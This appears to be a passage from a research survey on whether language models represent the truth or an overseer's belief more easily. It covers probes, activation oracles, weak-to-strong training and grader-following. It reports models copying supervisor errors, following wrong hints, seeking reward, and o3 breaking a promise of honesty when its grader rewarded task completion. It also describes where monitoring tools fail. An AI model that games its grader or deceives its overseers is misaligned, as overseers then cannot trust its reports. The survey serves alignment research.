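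They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding ten random words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that the representation of the truth stayed fairly stable, while the representation of the character's belief was sensitive to these changes. A probe for belief might therefore need more labels to work across many phrasings.

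The stories make truth unusually easy to detect because they state outright that the coworker swapped the milk. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that representing truth takes less computation than predicting belief, even though truth appears earlier, in more places and more robustly. A probe that succeeds in the first layers may rely on a simple cue, such as whether the statement matches the last change in the story. To work out Noor's belief, the model has to combine the truth with whether she saw the swap, since her belief matches the truth if she did and is the opposite if she did not. A linear probe can't get her belief by adding those two facts together, so it can detect the belief only after the model has combined them.

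In the SmartVault, by contrast, the truth is harder to work out than the overseer's belief. The footage shows a diamond, so the belief is easy to predict, but the theft has to be inferred. A better test would use stories in which a character sees convincing evidence and the reader has to work out that it is fake. Video models are also a step closer to the SmartVault, since they take footage as input. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) probed one called LLaVA-Next-Video and found many attention heads that captured the character's belief, including some that also captured the truth.

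### Information the model gathers only when asked

Probes can also miss an answer that the model has not yet put together. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container, one with beer and the other with coffee. To find out what information a given layer uses, they copied activations from one run of Llama-3-70B into another and observed how the answer changed.

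While reading the story, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second. When asked a question, it uses the character and the container to find the mark of the right drink, then uses that mark to fetch the word for the drink. The final position holds only the mark between layers 34 and 52, out of 80, and holds the word by about layer 56. If the story specifies who can see whom, the model does another lookup to add what one character learned by watching the other. Working out who saw what therefore seems to require an extra step, though the study did not time a matching question about the truth.

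Models may also gather facts about the world on demand. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B kept no consistent record of what every box in a story contained. It pieced together a box's contents only after reading a question about that box. A probe that reads the end of the story, before any question, could therefore underestimate how well both truth and belief can be read from the model.

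*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied how language models keep track of both belief and reality. The models read that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. They stored each color without marking it as Anna's belief or as the real color, and separated the two only at the question, by selecting which color to retrieve. So for facts that a text states openly, reporting the truth and predicting a belief use nearly all the same machinery. Any difference in the computation they need would come from the two selection rules, much as *a problem and three ideas* supposed.

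Sturgeon and colleagues also read both kinds of information, though less directly. They had models play historical figures and wrote false claims on matching topics, some that the figure would have believed and some the figure would have rejected. A probe separated the two groups with 95.2 percent accuracy. Its direction in the activations was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

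A model can therefore represent a figure's opinion separately from the truth, and simple probes can read either with about 95 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning Llama to play historical figures also left its representation of truth mostly unchanged. The figures' mistaken beliefs moved up by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. But the two probe accuracies come from different sets of statements, so their similarity is not evidence that truth and opinion are equally easy to read. The opinion probe might also rely on how old-fashioned a claim sounds rather than on a model of a particular person.

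### Tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary-language questions about another model's activations, whereas a probe answers only one question that researchers chose in advance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of a language model to accept activations in place of some of its input words. Their oracles matched or exceeded existing methods on tests that involve uncovering something hidden in a model.

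Activation oracles are still not consistently reliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy it describes is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree often enough. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts, even though those concepts may be present in the activations. An oracle's failure to mention a theft is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent one.

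Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation so that a second model can reconstruct it, have a related weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether a scoring system could pick out the true description of an activation from among alternatives. The system ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent descriptions of the same activation with one to four claims made false, it ranked the true one higher only 56 to 64 percent of the time. The SmartVault's owner needs this finer distinction, since "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "a fake is on the pedestal" could appear in otherwise identical descriptions.

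Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by letting the describer use several layers and positions at once. They tested whether the descriptions revealed hidden knowledge, showed that a hint had misled the model, or showed that it was making something up. Every score improved early in training, but extended training made some worse. There is also independent support for descriptions of at least one kind of hidden information, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that these descriptions became more or less common, as expected, when researchers made prompts more realistic or changed the relevant activations directly.

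These tools are poor measures of how easily truth or predicted belief can be read from a model's activations. Each one is itself a language model with its own knowledge of people and language, so it can do much processing that a linear probe could not. They might still help compare truth with predicted belief, if researchers asked the same oracle both questions about the same activations and counted how many training examples each question required.

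### What a fair comparison would need

No study appears to compare fairly how easily truth and predicted belief can be read from a language model. Bortoletto and colleagues come closest, because they used the same stories and the same kind of probe for both. But they compared accuracy across layers instead of description length, and their stories state the truth outright. Noor, a character in the stories, also differs from an overseer because the model learns about her from a few sentences, whereas a simulator has to predict whoever wrote the training labels.

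A better experiment could go as follows:

1. Researchers write questions on which the truth and the overseer's belief vary independently, with equal numbers of all four combinations of yes and no. A probe that reads the wrong one will then score 50 percent.
2. They vary what the text makes obvious. Some items state the truth and leave the belief to be inferred, some do the reverse, and some require the model to infer both.
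3. They keep the questions that the model can answer correctly in both forms. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a useful starting point: it first finds the model's own answer to a science or mathematics question, then adds a user who prefers a different one.
4. They train matched probes, with the same design, layers, word positions and number of labels. For each they record the online code length, the labels needed for a set accuracy and the earliest layer that works, and they repeat everything with arbitrary labels as a control.
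5. They repeat the test on several sizes of one model family, trained on the same data.

Researchers could make the overseer realistic by first fine-tuning each model on labels from a group of people with known systematic mistakes. The resulting models would resemble the quirky models, but they would learn human mistakes instead of errors generated by short rules.

Let Δ be the code length for truth minus the code length for the overseer's belief. Δ should be negative at every model size if truth always has the shorter code, and positive if the overseer's belief always does. If the scaling argument is right, Δ should start negative and become positive as models grow. A flat Δ across the available models would not refute that argument, because the sign could change at larger sizes.

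The researchers should also add subjects one at a time, since a comparison on a single question can mislead. In the invented example above, the truth probe needed 90 bits and the belief probe 380. Suppose each further subject adds 60 bits to the truth probe, because it needs new translation rules, but only 5 to the belief probe, because the same pointer works. With six subjects in total, the truth probe still needs fewer bits, 390 to 405, but with seven it needs more, 450 to 410. If models share human concepts and mark truth in a uniform way, the 60 bits should shrink toward 5, and the truth probe would remain smaller over many more subjects.

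Even this experiment would cover only facts that the researchers can establish, in models whose concepts are probably fairly close to human ones. It could not measure how hard it would be to translate a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours.

### Reading from outside and using from inside

How easily a probe can read a fact is only a rough guide to how easily a model can report it. With a probe, the researcher chooses which layer and word to read, supplies clean labels and reads the probe's output directly. A network answering in its own words has to carry the information from that layer to its output, using whatever connections training has built. A fact that is easy to read at layer 20 may be in a form that the later layers don't use.

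*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines this gap between what a probe can read and what drives behavior. It studies models instructed to answer truthfully, deceptively or neutrally. Earlier work had found that a linear probe could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions, but that doesn't show whether the model uses the same signal to produce its answer.

Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's activations along the direction that a probe used to read the character's belief. On stories with a mistaken character, the model's accuracy barely changed, from 33 to 30 percent. When they pushed along a direction for cases where the character accepts something false, accuracy rose to 66 percent. In the quirky models, two ways of fitting a probe recovered almost the same share of the truth on hard questions, 68 and 69 percent, but the directions they found differed greatly in how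 much they affected the model's output.

A probe can also make an answer seem harder for the model to produce than it is. Around layer 45 of Llama-3-70B, a probe for the word "beer" at the final position might find nothing, because the model has so far retrieved only a mark for the right drink, even though it needs just one more lookup to produce the word. A large model could similarly hold the truth in a form that its later layers can easily use but no simple probe can read. To estimate how hard each answer is for the model, researchers would have to train the model itself to give that answer, and measure how many examples and how much change to its parameters the training took.

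## Whether cost explains what trained models do

Researchers have trained language models in situations where the overseer was wrong, and recorded whether the models agreed with the overseer or gave the right answer. Differences in simplicity or computation can explain the results only if ordinary training penalizes long descriptions or heavy computation. Even if it does, other explanations are possible. Training rewards a model for copying mistakes in the labels, one policy may earn more reward than another, and a model may keep habits from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text.

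### Pressure toward short descriptions

Networks with enough parameters to memorize their training data often learn patterns that also hold for new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys attempts to explain this and finds that they share the idea that training tends to produce the simpler of the many models that fit the data perfectly. Classical learning theory has a proof that connects simplicity with success on new data, but it concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer explanations concern the simplicity of individual models and have no such proof. The survey also discusses an argument that the tendency toward simplicity comes from ReLU, a standard component of networks, and suits image classification better than tables of data. If so, the tendency depends partly on a network's design, not only on its training.

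*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimizing the overall size of a network's weights, which weight decay encourages, is already a very strong prior for functions that a short program can compute. It also cites a 2025 proof by Jacot that relates the size of the weights to the size of a circuit. ARC's sum-of-squares penalty may therefore track description length better than it appears to. What the penalty tracks should depend on whether the network can reuse weights. If the network uses the same weights at every step, their size counts once, however many steps it takes. If it can't, each repeated step needs its own weights, and the penalty grows with the computation.

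These results concern the smallest weights that could perform the task, and gradient descent with a little weight decay may end far from them. Changing the programming language also shifts description lengths by a constant, which could easily exceed the 9,000 bits that separate the two reporters in Christiano's example.

A preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily favor either reporter. According to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), the same bias that helps networks find real patterns in familiar data also leads them to rely on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar data. In the SmartVault, one such shortcut might be to answer yes whenever the footage shows a diamond. A reporter that used this rule would be neither a translator nor a full simulator.

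### Pressure toward fast answers

A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token (a word or part of a word), whether the question is easy or hard. Working out a fact by layer 20 of 80 lowers the loss no more than working it out by layer 79, so training rewards speed itself almost not at all. But the answer has to be ready by the last layer, and different computations have to share each layer's limited capacity. A simulator that needed 200 layers of inference could not run in a single pass, but one that needed 70 would have no direct disadvantage against a translator that needed 20.

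Models that write out their reasoning can do more computation by writing more, and developers can penalize the length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 1 point for matching the overseer's label and loses 0.00001 points per token. A policy that needs 2,000 extra tokens loses 0.02 points per question, so it has to match the label at least 2 percentage points more often to make up the difference. If the overseer is wrong on 1 percent of questions, reproducing those mistakes adds at most 0.01 points per question on average, so a truthful policy that is 2,000 tokens shorter scores higher. But if the truthful policy is the longer one, the penalty adds to the advantage of predicting the overseer's answer. The penalty also misses anything the model computes without writing it down, so a model that predicts the overseer's answer in one pass isn't penalized for that computation.

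Disuse could also affect which reporter training produces. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that reasoning a model never uses in training might atrophy. Its example is a model that seeks reward only to serve a long-term goal, and so has to keep checking whether seeking reward is still the best strategy, although in training the answer is always yes. If every label were correct, a reporter that translates and then substitutes the overseer's belief would also have a part that made no difference in training, because the substitution would never change its answer. Unfortunately, so would a translator whose rules for recognizing a fake diamond never affected a training answer.

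### Whether larger students copy more mistakes

The most direct evidence about copied mistakes comes from OpenAI researchers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. A small model, the supervisor, learned a task from correct labels and then labeled new examples. A larger student learned from the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. The researchers also trained each student on correct labels to find out how well it could do. They measured how much of the gap the student recovered:

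(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels would score 1.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often scored above 0.5. ChatGPT's reward models predict which of two replies a person would prefer, and on data for training them, students usually scored about 0.1. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones with the same supervisor.

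Larger students consistently agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn those errors. One would expect the opposite if models of these sizes were already past the point where simulation takes less computation than translation. But larger students may also have agreed less because they knew more, since a student that does not repeat the supervisor's mistake on a yes-or-no question must be right.

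For example, suppose the supervisor gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. Of those 300, a small student trained on correct labels would still miss 150, and a large student would miss 30. The small student would then agree with 50 percent of the supervisor's mistakes and the large one with 10 percent, even if neither was predicting the supervisor. To separate imitation from ignorance, researchers would have to count only the mistakes that the same student avoids when trained on correct labels.

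The course of training provides clearer evidence of imitation. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell as it trained on the supervisor's labels. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the recovered share by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires correct labels. The students seem to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. This suggests that the task was easier to learn, but because the labels contained errors, further training rewarded imitating the supervisor.

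Burns and colleagues caution that their setup may have made imitation unusually difficult. The students had probably never needed to represent how a smaller language model goes wrong, whereas future models will probably represent people very well. The truth may also have been easier to elicit than superhuman knowledge would be, because the pretraining data contained plenty of human-level answers to similar questions. Both differences favor truthful students. The tasks also used human concepts, so the experiment could not test what happens when a predictor's concepts become alien, the case the scaling argument depends on.

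They also tried methods that limit how much a student can change. Stronger weight decay did not significantly improve results, nor did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Low-rank adaptation, which restricts the changes to each layer, did not help either. These tests were preliminary and not carefully tuned, and the students were already poor at imitating. Still, they are among the few direct tests of anything like ARC's complexity penalties, and they showed no sign that such penalties favor the truth.

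Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, did help. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovered share on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The reward works by reducing the penalty for disagreeing with the supervisor.

### What happens when copying is easy

Burns and colleagues then made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's label as someone's opinion and asked what the model thought. The average recovered share fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the reward for confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The pointer argument predicts this kind of result, since a student that can find the overseer's answer in one place can copy it without working out the truth.

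However, the supplied opinion matched every label, including the wrong ones, so copying it also fitted the data better than reporting the truth did. In another experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's representations of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and the student barely outperformed the supervisor. When the researchers flipped labels at random, with the same error rate, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels. Mistakes in the labels are therefore harmful mainly when the student can predict them, as Christiano argued in the example of the hidden chair.

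A cleaner test would supply the overseer's opinion during training only on questions where that opinion was correct, and then measure how often the student copied it when it was wrong. Label errors could no longer favor copying. If the student still copied, it would have to be because copying was easier to learn or because pretraining had already taught it to defer to opinions in a prompt.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) reports a related experiment. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain option, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the hints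 were right during training, then tested each resulting model on 512 questions with wrong hints.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. Random guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so a hint with that accuracy is worthless, while one that is right half the time is quite useful to a model that can't yet do the arithmetic.

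The researchers describe the change with an equation from evolutionary biology, due to George Price. Let *s* be 1 for an answer that follows the hint and 0 for any other, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability. The change in how often the model follows hints is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*).

Suppose 30 percent of answers follow the hint, and an update makes each of them 20 percent more likely because they were correct more often. The share rises to 36 percent, and the covariance is 0.06. Estimates of the covariance stayed close to the measured change, with a final difference of less than 0.033 in each condition. But for a trait like this, the equation is true by definition, so the match checks the calculation without explaining why following hints was rewarded more than solving the problems.

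The reward was always correct, so label errors don't explain the outcome. Reward alone doesn't explain it either, because solving every problem would have earned twice as much as following hints that were right half the time. Copying a letter is far simpler than computing (36 + 22) × 6, and it earns reward from the first update. Difficulty does seem to matter here, but it is the difficulty of finding a policy in training rather than of describing or running one. The model was also small and had to answer with a single letter, so it may never have had a realistic chance of learning the arithmetic.

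### When admitting a mistake is the easy option

Copying was the easy option in those experiments, but OpenAI designed its 2025 confession training to make honesty the easy option. After the model answers as usual, developers ask it for a confession, in which it reports whether the answer complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on the confession's honesty and doesn't change the reward for the answer. OpenAI assumes that surfacing misbehavior takes less work than covering it up, making it the "path of least resistance" to a high reward.

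OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking in this way and tested whether it would make up facts, ignore instructions, scheme or hack its reward. When the model lied or left out a failing in its answer, it often admitted this in its confession. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, and OpenAI found the most support for its assumption in cases of egregious misbehavior.

The modest improvement suggests that much of the honesty was there before confession training, perhaps as a habit from earlier training. The design also removes the usual reason to lie, since a confession cannot lower the reward for the answer. A model might confess because it has nothing to gain from a cover story, even if inventing one would take no extra effort. To test whether that effort matters, developers could compare how often models confess to misbehavior that is easy to conceal and to misbehavior that takes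 an elaborate story to conceal, while keeping the judge equally likely to detect both. The reward for a confession still depends on what a judge believes, so a model that predicted the judge's beliefs would confess to whatever the judge could recognize. This may be why confession works best in egregious cases.

### Models that follow their grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how far models act on what they believe their grader wants. A grader is the automated process that scores a model in reinforcement learning, so it plays the overseer's part. If the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers behave identically. The researchers separated them by changing the model's beliefs:

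1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one behavior and some other authority prefers the opposite.
2. They wrote a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks, and compared what they did.

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one task, the model promised to be honest and could then complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

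| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completing the task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to adopt the grader's preferred style also rose over the run. When the documents described conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later model was simply more responsive to anything it read.

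The network did not grow between these stages, so this is not the reversal that ARC predicted for larger models. Reward is a more natural explanation. If a grader sometimes rewards behavior the developers did not want, a model that tracks the grader gets more reward than one that tracks the developers' intentions. Consistent with this, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 lowered the model's reward in training, so that representation was helping it score well.

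Simplicity could still be part of the explanation. A single rule such as "do what the grader rewards" may be shorter than a list of what each developer or user wants. But the experiment didn't vary the length of either policy while keeping the reward the same. It also tested what models do rather than what they report, and a model that breaks a promise because its grader rewards doing so might still describe the world accurately when asked.

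The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right. If they are, reinforcement learning does not always produce grader-following, and the details of the environments and rewards matter.

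### Why varied training might matter

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to bring numbers to a debate that has relied mostly on qualitative arguments, such as the argument that more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, like seeking reward.

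The post *Physics of RL* proposes this as a hypothesis and uses a toy model to illustrate how it could happen. In each environment, a model either reasons about its reward or uses a local skill that doesn't require such reasoning. Whichever gets more reward becomes more common, and each improves with use. Progress in one environment carries over to similar ones.

Suppose a local skill is initially three times as quick to learn as reasoning about reward. Each further environment raises the skill's learning speed by 1 percent of its original value, and the reasoning's by 10 percent of its original value, because the same reasoning applies almost everywhere. With one environment, the skill's speed is 3 and the reasoning's is 1. With 101 environments, they are 6 and 11, so reasoning about reward improves faster. In the post's simulations, a model came to reason about reward most of the time if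 training was varied enough, even if it did so very rarely at first. This held as long as such reasoning was more effective on average than local skills and carried over to other environments at least as well.

This mechanism needs no penalty on length or computation, but we would expect a similar result from a simplicity penalty. If each environment needs its own 200-bit trick and a general strategy takes 5,000 bits, the general strategy is shorter than the combined tricks once there are more than 25 environments. Redwood Research says a widely applicable pattern might spread because training reinforces it in more situations or because regularization favors it. Finding that varied training increases reward-seeking would therefore not show which of the two was responsible.

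The toy model explicitly leaves out penalties on long reasoning. A commenter wanted one included, because it could favor or disfavor reasoning about reward. Such reasoning saves effort if it replaces many separate skills. But if the model still needs every local skill and must also think about the grader, the extra reasoning is wasted, and training should favor improving the skills directly. The same commenter pointed out that a strategy can work across many environments without being reward-seeking, as arithmetic does. Reporting what the predictor represents could be another such strategy, if graders in most environments can recognize a true answer.
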